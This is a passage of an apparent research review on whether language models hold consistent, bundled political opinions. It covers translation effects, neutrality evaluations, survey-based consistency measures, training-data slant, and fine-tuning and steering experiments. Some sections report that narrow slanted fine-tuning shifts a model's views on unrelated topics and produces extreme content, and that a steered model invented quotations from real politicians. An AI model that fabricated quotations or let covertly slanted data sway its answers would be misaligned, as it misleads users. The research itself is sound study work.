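Other changes may not be contradictions. Eight of the nine models changed their stance under at least one technique when asked whether Palestinians are entitled to their land. But one of the reversed questions was whether Israelis are entitled to *their* land, and a model can consistently say yes to both. Changes in response to an argument also differ from random ones. GPT-5 said that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, but after reading a brief counterargument it denied that they were the main motivation. This shows that its answer was easy to change, although it may have been stable until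 then.

Translation had the largest effect on the seven models that could answer in other languages. For disputes between countries with different languages, 37 per cent of stances reversed when the researchers switched languages. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that using a country's language leads a model to draw more on text written from that country's point of view.

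### One questionnaire in several languages

Changing the language has less effect on a model's overall lean. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*). All five scored on the economic left in every language, and 14 of the 15 social scores were libertarian.

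Their exact positions were less stable. GPT-3.5's economic score was −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French, while Qwen-2.5's varied by only 0.3 between languages. When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order on each axis. Some of these switches mean little because the models were almost tied. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

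Machine translations produced much the same differences as the official ones, so a few badly translated statements can't explain the pattern. But paraphrasing the English questionnaire moved four models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. In the paraphrased versions, the 2.1-point gap between GPT-3.5's Spanish and English scores disappeared.

Answers to individual statements changed less than this might suggest. Across the 62 statements, answers to the original and paraphrased English versions correlated at 0.92. This figure is not comparable to a test-retest correlation of 0.92 among people, which would be calculated across people answering the same question twice. A high correlation across statements is easier to achieve because some statements attract much more agreement than others.

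Debevc and colleagues found smaller effects of language in their 14-language study, often 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few significant differences between five Western European languages. That study kept only the six of its 15 models that passed its robustness criteria, so it provides little evidence about less stable models.

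These results support the claim that a model leans left on this questionnaire, but they don't justify ranking similar models by their scores in a single language. Debevc and colleagues also found that scores changed systematically when models wrote a free answer before choosing an option.

### Firm answers and easy questions

Moore and colleagues found that assistants were very consistent on women's rights and income inequality but inconsistent on euthanasia and religious freedom. In the study by Alali and colleagues, no model changed its view that Palestinians are oppressed or that four Arab states were wrong to blockade Qatar. Only Mistral-7B changed its stance on equal rights for women or on which side was justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine. But all nine models changed their stance at least once on the role of religion in politics, and eight did so on the Arab Spring and on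 Kashmir.

Prominence helps too. Scores on VAL-Bench were higher for issues of wider relevance to society, even among models that almost never refused.

Constraint is hard to measure across models. Their firmest answers are mostly on issues where they agree, which leaves little variation to correlate. The models disagree on the Arab Spring and religion, but their answers there are also unstable, so the correlations may largely reflect noise. China is an exception. DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on Tibet and the South China Sea under every technique, while most of the other models opposed it on both.

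### Models trained not to take sides

An assistant may also decline to answer political questions because its developer trained it to. This differs from a non-attitude because the assistant may decline very consistently, and from centrism because a centrist takes a position in the middle.

OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage their models from taking sides on contested political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. Its test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions to equally charged conservative ones. A model grades each response from 0 to 1 for presenting opinions as its own and for four other faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

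The worst-case scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. Overall, the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. The training had not entirely removed personal opinions, which were among the most common forms of bias when it did appear. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show political bias. But most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is a poor guide to bias in those that are.

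Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its Claude models on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify them as liberal or conservative. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from opposing political perspectives. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, Grok 4 96, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which is a concern because Anthropic was testing its own models, but the results were broadly similar when GPT-5 was the grader.

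Claude Opus 4.1 did well on both this test and VAL-Bench, where it scored 66. Both ask a model to respond to opposite sides, and VAL-Bench seems to penalise what this test rewards, but a model can write a good essay for either side while declining to say that it believes both. A model that helps both sides even-handedly may therefore have a stable opinion or none.

Successful training of this kind leaves few default answers to correlate. A model that declines to answer leaves a blank in the table, and if every model says that reasonable people disagree, their answers don't vary and so can't be correlated. The remaining answers are mostly to questions with a broad consensus, on which the models tend to agree anyway.

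Researchers can get around refusals by forcing a choice. Debevc and colleagues read the probabilities of the four options directly, so their models could not refuse. The answers resemble non-attitudes in one way, because a neutral assistant might never have given them without being forced. But they need not be random. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its share of strong answers to the economic statements fell from 61 to 21 per cent, while the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. The instruction made the answers milder but left most of the lean, though an instruction is not the same as training.

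## Whether one model's own answers form a bundle

A model can hold firm but unrelated positions on guns, abortion and taxes. Aldahoul and colleagues made the fullest attempt so far to find out how a model's own positions fit together. They conclude that models are about as consistent as strongly partisan Americans, but their measure of consistency is another measure of political lean.

### Models as voters, legislators and judges

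The main comparison uses 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The questions cover eight subjects, including gun control, immigration, abortion, climate change and policing. The researchers told 43 models to pretend to be an American voter, without specifying a party, age or race, and to answer each question with one word, such as "support" or "oppose".

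Researchers scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they divide evenly. The median voter's variance was 0.79. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models averaged 0.60.

The models also voted as House members on 1,221 measures that Congress had considered since 2007 and decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices. A model scored +1 for siding with the majority of Republicans and −1 for siding with the majority of Democrats. The researchers scored real legislators and justices by whether they sided with their own party's majority. The median variance of these scores was 0.19 for legislators and 0.30 for justices, compared with 0.66 for models voting on measures and 0.99 for models deciding cases.

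Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, a model's consistency depends on recognising the liberal answer. Converse's self-described Socialist had a similar difficulty because nobody had told him the Socialist position on public housing.

### Why the variance measures lean

When every answer is +1 or −1, every squared answer is 1. If $m$ is the respondent's average answer and $p$ is the share of answers on one side, the variance is therefore

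$$V = 1 - m^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

So the variance depends only on how many answers fall on each side. It can be converted back into a share, treating each group's figure as if it came from one typical respondent:

| | Variance | Answers on the more common side |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators, with own party | 0.19 | 95% |
| Justices, with own side | 0.30 | 92% |
| Models, survey | 0.60 | 82% |
| Strong partisans, survey | 0.61 | 81% |
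| Models, bills | 0.66 | 79% |
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% |
| Models, cases | 0.99 | 55% |

The models split almost evenly between the two parties on cases, but on bills a typical model is nearly as one-sided as on the survey. Aldahoul and colleagues, however, describe the split as almost even on both bills and cases.

The comparison with politicians is also not quite fair. On votes that divide the parties, the two ways of scoring give the same variance. But when both majorities vote the same way, a legislator who joins them counts as loyal, while a model that joins them has sided with both parties, so neither +1 nor −1 is the right score. Such agreement is common on the Supreme Court, where many decisions are unanimous or close to it.

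The more serious limitation is that the variance does not reflect which answers go together. Two models could each give 38 liberal and 8 conservative answers, with one conservative on all eight policing questions and liberal on everything else, and the other's conservative answers scattered across subjects for no apparent reason. Both would receive the same score, although the first model's answers are much easier to predict.

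A low score also doesn't require any connection between opinions. Suppose a thousand models learned each of their answers to the 46 questions independently, with an 82 per cent chance of landing on the liberal side each time. Their average variance would be about 0.58, slightly more "consistent" than strong partisans, but their answers to any two questions would be uncorrelated across the models.

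Now suppose half the models are liberal on each question with a probability of 82 per cent, and the other half are conservative with the same probability. The average variance is still 0.58, but any two questions now correlate at about 0.41. Averaging over all respondents shows what has changed:

$$1-\overline{V} = \operatorname{Var}(m) + \overline{m}^{\,2}$$

The first term on the right is how much respondents differ in overall lean. It is large when answers to different questions vary together, so it reflects constraint. The second term is the lean that all respondents share, and it can be large without any constraint. Strong partisans and the models have almost the same score for different reasons. Strong partisans include both Democrats and Republicans, so their low variance comes mainly from the first term. The models all fall on the Democratic side, so theirs comes mainly from the second.

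Aldahoul and colleagues' second measure has the same problem. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each respondent's position on a left–right scale, and treated a more precise estimate as a sign of inconsistency, because the survey locates people in the middle most precisely. But in this kind of model, both the estimate and its precision depend on a weighted total of the answers, so two respondents with the same total get the same score, whatever combination of answers produced it.

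### Offsetting positions or strong partisanship?

Aldahoul and colleagues make another claim that is hard to reconcile with the models' resemblance to strong partisans. They argue that the models' apparent moderation results from strong partisan positions that offset one another. For this they placed each model on a separate scale for each issue, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. These are some of the positions:

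| | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4 | Mistral Large | Phi 3.5 MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Guns | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.65 |
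| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.84 | 1.45 |

GPT-4o is level with or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue. The others have some strongly conservative positions, and Phi 3.5 MoE fits the description of offsetting extremes well, but it is unusual. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3 per cent are to the right of the average strong Republican, which is far too few to offset the rest.

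The "moderate" label comes mainly from the comparison with politicians, which placed many models between the two parties in Congress. The models are not moderate overall on the voter survey, so there is no moderation there that offsetting positions could explain. Their resemblance to strong partisans comes from counting all 46 survey answers. The two findings are compatible if we drop the word "offset" from the claim, because a typical model is liberal on about four questions in five, and some models are clearly conservative on an issue or two. Strong partisans also depart from their own side on about one question in five.

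The issue scores are also rough. Immigration has only four questions, and the models' scores on it cluster at 0.00, 0.50 and 0.94, so changing a single answer can apparently move a model half the distance between the parties.

### A direct test across models

The published positions also allow a direct test for static constraint, by correlating each pair of issues across models. Of the 39 models with published positions for 2022, 32 have the same score on health care, so that issue is almost useless for this test. Scores on guns, immigration, abortion and policing vary more. Among these four issues, immigration and abortion correlate at 0.57. The other five correlations range from −0.27 to 0.11, which is within what chance would produce with 39 unrelated models.

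Among voters, the first principal component explains 32 per cent of the variance in the 46 answers. If every pair of questions were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.30, and correlations between whole issues would be higher. So on this evidence, knowing that an American voter is relatively conservative on guns would be quite useful for predicting their position on policing or abortion, but knowing the same about a model would not help much.

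This is only weak evidence against a bundle, because the models differ little from one another and each issue score rests on a few answers, both of which weaken correlations. The one strong correlation is also less convincing than it looks, because some of the models are closely related. For example, the two versions of Llama 3.1 have the same score on immigration and nearly the same score on abortion.

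### Without the voter role

An instruction to answer as "a U.S. voter" describes nobody in particular, so it is not quite a persona prompt, but it doesn't elicit the model's default answers either. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with other prompts and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

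Among the 33 models that kept answering most of the questions, kappa averaged 0.72 when the researchers asked the question without assigning a role and 0.62 when they told the model to answer "as an LLM". For a model that gives liberal answers 82 per cent of the time, both values mean that about nine answers in ten stayed the same. The voter role therefore doesn't explain the liberal lean. A model imitating a typical American voter should also have come out much closer to the centre.

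Some of the other models largely stopped taking sides. The share of questions with a usable answer fell to 81 per cent on average when the researchers gave the model no role, and to 74 per cent when they addressed it as an LLM. Models trained to stay neutral are probably more likely to drop out of the comparison, so they may not be as stable as the remaining 33.

People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "support" and "oppose". The researchers took political questions that Americans had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models without assigning them a role. Three other models then judged 883 sets of responses. By majority vote, they rated 64 to 80 per cent of responses "neutral", depending on the model. All five models leaned liberal overall. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest share of conservative responses (13 per cent), but 20 per cent of its responses were liberal. It leaned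 conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The judges often disagreed about individual responses (average kappa 0.38), so small differences between models may not mean much.

These default positions may have little influence on users. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, a three-minute conversation with a model that wasn't told to persuade them had no detectable effect on their policy views. A model told to argue for one side had an effect about 10 percentage points larger.

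### Left on welfare, right on law and order

In an earlier European study, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) separated a lean from a bundle more carefully. They call a preference on a particular policy a "political bias" and reserve "political worldview" for preferences that are also consistent across policies. They took 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and counted a model's answer only if it stayed consistent when the statement was paraphrased, when it was negated, and when the answer options were reordered.

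The larger models agreed most with left-wing parties. They favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. But they also favoured law and order, which the researchers classify as right-wing, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. The largest of these models were Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, so the exact pattern may be out of date. Some of the newer models in the American study also combine liberal views on most issues with a conservative view on policing, but GPT-4o does not.

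This mixture does not fit the left–right bundle, but the opinions in it may still be related. In their 141-country study of public opinion, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman found almost no connection between people's social and economic views in 50 of the 83 countries they could compare. Wanting both generous welfare and strict policing is therefore not in itself a sign of incoherence. A model with that combination might have learned it as a package or learned each part separately, and its answers would look the same either way.

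### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two ways of asking models about Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler put its questions to 66 models and placed the models on a map with 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models clustered on the centre-left, nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party.

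The second was a set of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Nine leading models read the official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no, but one refused too often for its answers to be usable. On Smartvote, the other eight generally agreed most with left-wing parties and less with each party further right. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties than with any others. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

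Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a concrete proposal comes with costs. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this description especially well. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

Grok's votes also show a second weakness of the variance measure, which can make a highly predictable respondent look inconsistent if the pattern in its answers isn't left-right. The rule "vote no" predicts 45 of Grok's 48 votes. Barmettler classified 40 of the proposals as progressive or conservative, and if we score Grok's votes on these as left or right, they divide 18 to 22. The variance is then 0.99, which looks like complete inconsistency and is the same as for the American models deciding court cases.

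Some of the other models may also appear centrist because they remember the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 98 per cent of the referendums, most of which probably took place before its training ended. A model that votes for whichever side won will agree most with the parties that most often win, so memory could explain why models moved towards the centre parties, although Barmettler argues that it could not. A better argument against memory is that models did not match the result significantly less often in referendums held after their release. But that comparison rests on few referendums, with only eight after release for each of the two models whose figures Barmettler gives.

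A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models, a correlation weaker than about 0.7 in either direction can't be distinguished from chance, so the two may still be connected.

The 66 Smartvote respondents are a larger sample, but they vary too little to be much use for studying constraint. They differed less from one another on the main left–right dimension than members of the same party do in most Swiss parties. Nineteen leading models, each from a different family, had an average agreement score of 92 with one another, compared with 89 between politicians of the same party.

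### Does political text or later training create the pattern?

If models do have a coherent default position, it could come from their training text. Most citizens seldom write about politics, and those who do are likely to be more engaged and to hold more tightly connected opinions. A model trained on their writing might learn the same bundles of views. Alternatively, developers might create the coherence later, when they turn a base model into an assistant. It seems that base models would already be coherent under the first explanation but not under the second.

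Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the 2022 survey. The shares of liberal answers below follow from their figures:

| | Variance, base | Variance, tuned | Liberal answers, base | Liberal answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 59% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 74% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 53% | 80% |

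The comparison is good evidence that tuning strengthens the models' lean to the left. The researchers suggest that tuning also organises the models' positions into a more coherent profile, but the comparison is no evidence of this, because the two halves of the table contain the same information. A model that goes from 53 to 80 per cent liberal answers must also go from a variance of 1.00 to about 0.63.

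The base models' mixed answers don't refute the first explanation either. Suppose every author in the training data is perfectly consistent, and half are liberal and half conservative. A question with no context doesn't show which kind of author's text a base model is continuing, so both answers are about equally likely, and small differences in wording determine which one gets the slightly higher probability. The model's 46 answers would then look inconsistent even though every author it learned from was consistent. A bundle would appear only when the prompt revealed something about the author, as happens when a model plays a Republican or a Democrat. Training on engaged authors could therefore make a model good at predicting which opinions go together without giving it a bundle of its own.

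In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents used to train three families of open models and had other language models classify them. In the initial training text, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. We can't tell from this ratio who wrote the documents or how engaged the writers were.

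The researchers then compared the share of documents for and against each of eight broad policies with the models' own answers. The two correlated at 0.88 on average, and at about 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3. The base model's result contradicts the view that later training creates the lean from nothing, although a correlation over eight policies doesn't prove that the text caused the answers. The correlation also fits issue-by-issue learning very well, because a model that picked up the most common position on each policy separately would match the text closely and lean left overall without connecting any policy to another.

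The two studies could be reconciled if base models lean in the same direction as assistants, but weakly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports figures that fit this. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55 per cent, with a spread of only 9 percentage points across questions. For the tuned version, the average was 50 per cent and the spread was 41 points. Tuning seems to have turned slight preferences into definite answers. But a base model may also have no preference at all. In the same tests, the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

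Other comparisons give stronger evidence that instruction tuning changes a model's political lean than that it changes the consistency of its answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which covers 11 models and 88,110 responses, found that instruction-tuned models were generally further left, but that measures of their position were often unstable. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), tuning made neutral answers more common in all three model families tested. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, tuning raised agreement across prompts from 63 to 70 per cent for Qwen 2.5 but left it at 68 per cent for Gemma 3.

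Barmettler favours later training as the cause, partly because Chinese and Western models reach similar positions when they answer in German. He argues that they should differ more if the initial training text were responsible. But Ceron and Nikolaev's team found nearly the same positions even in collections of web text with no overlap, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the eight policies. Models from different countries could therefore converge simply because they learned from similar text.

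Most likely, initial training gives a model a weak lean on many separate issues, and later training amplifies it. In OLMo 3's later training data, political documents are rarer but more one-sided, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The data from the first stage of that later training also lean more strongly than the initial text on five of the eight policies. Developers may therefore have shifted many opinions directly, one at a time, or shifted a few and changed the others indirectly. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires training a model on one issue and testing it on the rest.

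## Whether changing one opinion changes the others

Changing one of a model's opinions and checking whether the others change is a stronger test for a coherent bundle of views than any correlation between them. Political scientists test people for dynamic constraint in the same way, and their work shows how much such a test can establish.

### A causal model of opinion change

Coppock and Green describe opinion change with four variables. $Z$ is information about issue A, such as a newspaper article. $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are a person's opinions on issues A and B, and $I$ is their belief system, which researchers can't observe directly. The experimenter randomly chooses who receives $Z$, so the people who read the article don't otherwise differ systematically from those who don't.

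The information may affect the belief system or either opinion, the belief system may affect the opinions, and $Y_A$ may affect $Y_B$. Coppock and Green assume that a belief system which affects one of the opinions affects both, since otherwise it would be too narrow to deserve the name. That leaves five things that can each be present or absent, and so $2^5=32$ possible causal diagrams. Opinions are dynamically constrained in the diagrams where the information works through the belief system:

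$$Z \longrightarrow I \longrightarrow Y_A \text{ and } Y_B$$

If an article changes $Y_A$ but not $Y_B$, it can't have worked through the belief system, because that would have changed both. If both opinions change, the article may have worked through the belief system, but it may also have affected each opinion directly, or $Y_A$ may have affected $Y_B$ without any wider belief system. The test is therefore better at ruling out dynamic constraint than at establishing it.

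Dynamic constraint doesn't require static constraint either. If an article moved everyone's opinions on two issues by the same amount, the opinions would change together, but the correlation between them would stay the same, even if it was zero.

### People change one opinion at a time

In their main experiment, Coppock and Green used four published opinion articles that argued for libertarian positions, one each on transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the regulation of Wall Street. Participants read one article or none, then answered four questions on each subject. All the articles criticised wasteful government and distorted markets, so a reader persuaded by one had some reason to reconsider the other subjects too.

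The researchers ran the experiment on two online samples of the public, recruited through the services MTurk and Lucid, and on 2,181 professionals, including congressional staff and journalists. The effects are in standard deviations:

| | Professionals | Public (MTurk) | Public (Lucid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation across subjects | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Effect on the article's own subject | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
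| Effect on the other subjects | 0.01 | 0.004 | −0.02 |

The articles clearly changed opinions on their own subjects but had almost no effect on other opinions. Across the three samples, the effect on other subjects was 1.4 per cent of the effect on the targeted one, with a confidence interval from −8 to 6 per cent. The other opinions still had not changed to match when the researchers asked again after ten days and after a month.

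The professionals' opinions were the most strongly correlated, yet they too changed their minds on one subject at a time. The estimate for the professionals alone is imprecise, with an interval from about −26 to 26 per cent, so a modest spillover to their other opinions remains possible.

Results were similar for more closely related issues. Agreement that employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians rose by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale when the question mentioned employers' deeply held religious convictions. Opinions on same-sex marriage and school prayer didn't noticeably change, although they correlated with the first opinion at 0.3 to 0.7. In another experiment, a graph that made the growth of income inequality look steep added about 25 percentage points to the share of people who believed inequality had risen. The graph had little or no effect on whether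 they thought the economic system was fair.

Coppock and Green concede that the people who are easiest to persuade may also be those whose opinions are least connected, in which case these experiments would miss the links between everyone else's opinions. They also cite an exception from earlier research, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights changed people's views on gay rights.

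Elites' opinions may correlate because other people keep demanding consistency, even if elites don't adjust their opinions to fit one another without prompting. In a small additional experiment, between 24 and 30 per cent of participants contradicted themselves, for instance by preferring a smaller government but wanting more spending on education. The researchers pointed this out to half of them. Those who preferred a smaller government then favoured less spending on five other items, by about 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators constantly correct politicians in the same way.

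### Training a model on one topic

Researchers have mostly run the equivalent experiment on language models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers from one topic, after removing questions that touched on the others, and tested the models on all six.

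GPT-4 classified each response as left, right or neutral. A model's score is the share of right-leaning responses minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. These are the scores before and after training on right-leaning answers about immigration, one of the topics whose effects spread least:

| Topic tested | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
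| Immigration | −0.29 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Economy | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Gender | −0.85 | 0.40 | −0.78 | −0.08 |
| Race | −0.82 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.19 |
| Science | −0.52 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

GPT-3.5 moved to the right on the five other topics, on average 94 per cent as far as it did on immigration. Llama 2 moved 35 per cent as far on average, although its answers on guns moved left. These percentages are rough because the topics started from different positions, but both are far above the 1.4 per cent found in people. In further tests, training Llama 2 on 100 answers about gender shifted its position on some other topics. So did training it on 1,000 such answers when they made up only 2 per cent of the examples.

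The test may have encouraged the spillover. Its prompt called for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", whether right, left or neutral. A model that has just learned to write right-leaning answers would likely choose a right-leaning ideology. The scores may show which ideology a model picks when it has to pick one, rather than how its ordinary answers changed. The models also moved in the expected directions on the Political Compass questionnaire, so the effect wasn't confined to questions GPT-4 wrote.

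Training data that is less political can change a model's opinions in a much less orderly way. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, but the two gave similar answers to nine political questions, with no clear tilt either way. For example, each expressed more support than the original model for both gun rights and abortion.

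The original model had put at least 95 per cent of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions, while both trained models spread theirs more widely. The trained models also gave contradictory answers. The southern model, for example, sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and then wrote that marriage equality was a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or may simply have learned to state opinions. The training data could have contributed to the spread, because each set paired one question with nearly a hundred different answers, and a model can fit such data only by spreading its probability over many of them. The experiment shows that narrow training can disturb a model's political answers, but it doesn't show that the answers move as a bundle.

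### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran a more careful test with GPT-4.1. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. The right-leaning answers favoured free markets and fiscal restraint. All the answers were factually defensible, kept to economics and used dry academic prose. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, then asked each copy about ten other ideological subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. A language model scored how far left or right the responses leaned.

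Right-leaning training moved the average score by −0.19 and left-leaning training moved it by +0.17, where negative means a move to the right. Answers also shifted on everyday subjects such as holidays and food, but barely changed on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The pattern was the same in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge and on questions from American opinion surveys. On the survey questions, a score for partisan lean fell from 0.05 in the original model to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

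Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right, possibly because balanced economics is to the right of GPT-4.1's usual position. This makes the original model an awkward baseline. The difference of 0.36 between the right- and left-trained copies is a cleaner measure, since both were trained on the same questions and only the slant of the answers differed.

Ordinary business data had similar effects. Slanted answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance produced about three quarters of the shift. Fifty pieces of workplace advice that presented individual problems as structural ones moved the model left almost as much as the left-leaning economics answers did.

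On eight neutrally worded questions about social groups, 28 per cent of the right-trained model's responses contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's. The left-trained model was sometimes receptive to arguments for political violence. But the right-trained model's extremity score rose on prompts from both sides, from 0.09 to 0.28 on those that probed for hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on those that probed for hard-left views. The judge seems to have scored how extreme a response was rather than its direction, so the model may have answered left-wing prompts with right-wing extremism. It may also have become more willing to go along with any leading prompt, which would be a loss of caution rather than a sign of linked opinions.

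The spillover was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, where the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09. It also weakened when the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-trained GPT-4.1 then kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten subjects, while the right-trained version differed on only two. Developers who include plenty of general data could therefore see much less spillover, although the researchers tested only a 1:1 ratio.

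### Political neurons and directions

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain spillover by studying individual neurons inside the network. Neurons are units that produce some of the numbers, called activations, that each layer computes as the model processes text. The researchers used Chen and colleagues' data to train left- and right-leaning versions of four open models on each of the six topics, and looked for neurons whose activations differed strongly between the two versions.

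About 4.35 per cent of neurons differed on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65 per cent differed on only some topics. The researchers then copied activations from a right-leaning version into the original model while it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of a topic's own neurons mainly affected that topic. There were nearly seven times as many general neurons, which may explain some of their broader effect but wouldn't explain why the smaller set mainly affected one topic.

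If the general neurons cause the spillover, freezing them during training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20 per cent. This appears to be an absolute fall of about 0.2 in their spillover score, because the average for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a reduction of a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spillover. On either calculation most of it remained, so the general neurons explain only part of it. As in Chen and colleagues' study, the test prompt told the models to write from a political leaning.

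Other researchers treat a set of activations as a point in a space with many dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that separates left from right. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the activations $x$ of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text. They then fitted weights $\theta$ to predict the politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on votes in Congress:

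$$\hat{y} = \theta^{\top}x$$

For the best heads, predicted and actual positions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 among politicians left out of the fitting. The same weights also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they captured more than individual politicians' voting records.

To test whether the direction affects what a model writes, Kim and colleagues added it to the activations during writing:

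$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. Positive values of $\alpha$ made the models' written statements more conservative on all nine issues tested. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that directions learned from English text also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the directions can't consist only of English political vocabulary.

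Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18 of 32, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored further towards the Republican end of this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly for 64 per cent of tweets.

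Tam pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. Some positions reversed. Completing a prompt about a public health insurance scheme for all Americans, the model praised fairer coverage when pushed to the left and warned about taxes when pushed to the right. Other answers changed mainly in style. The model opposed repealing Barack Obama's health care law under both pushes, but cited different authorities. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. Some less political answers changed too, such as which cities it recommended moving to, but its advice on cars and home energy did not.

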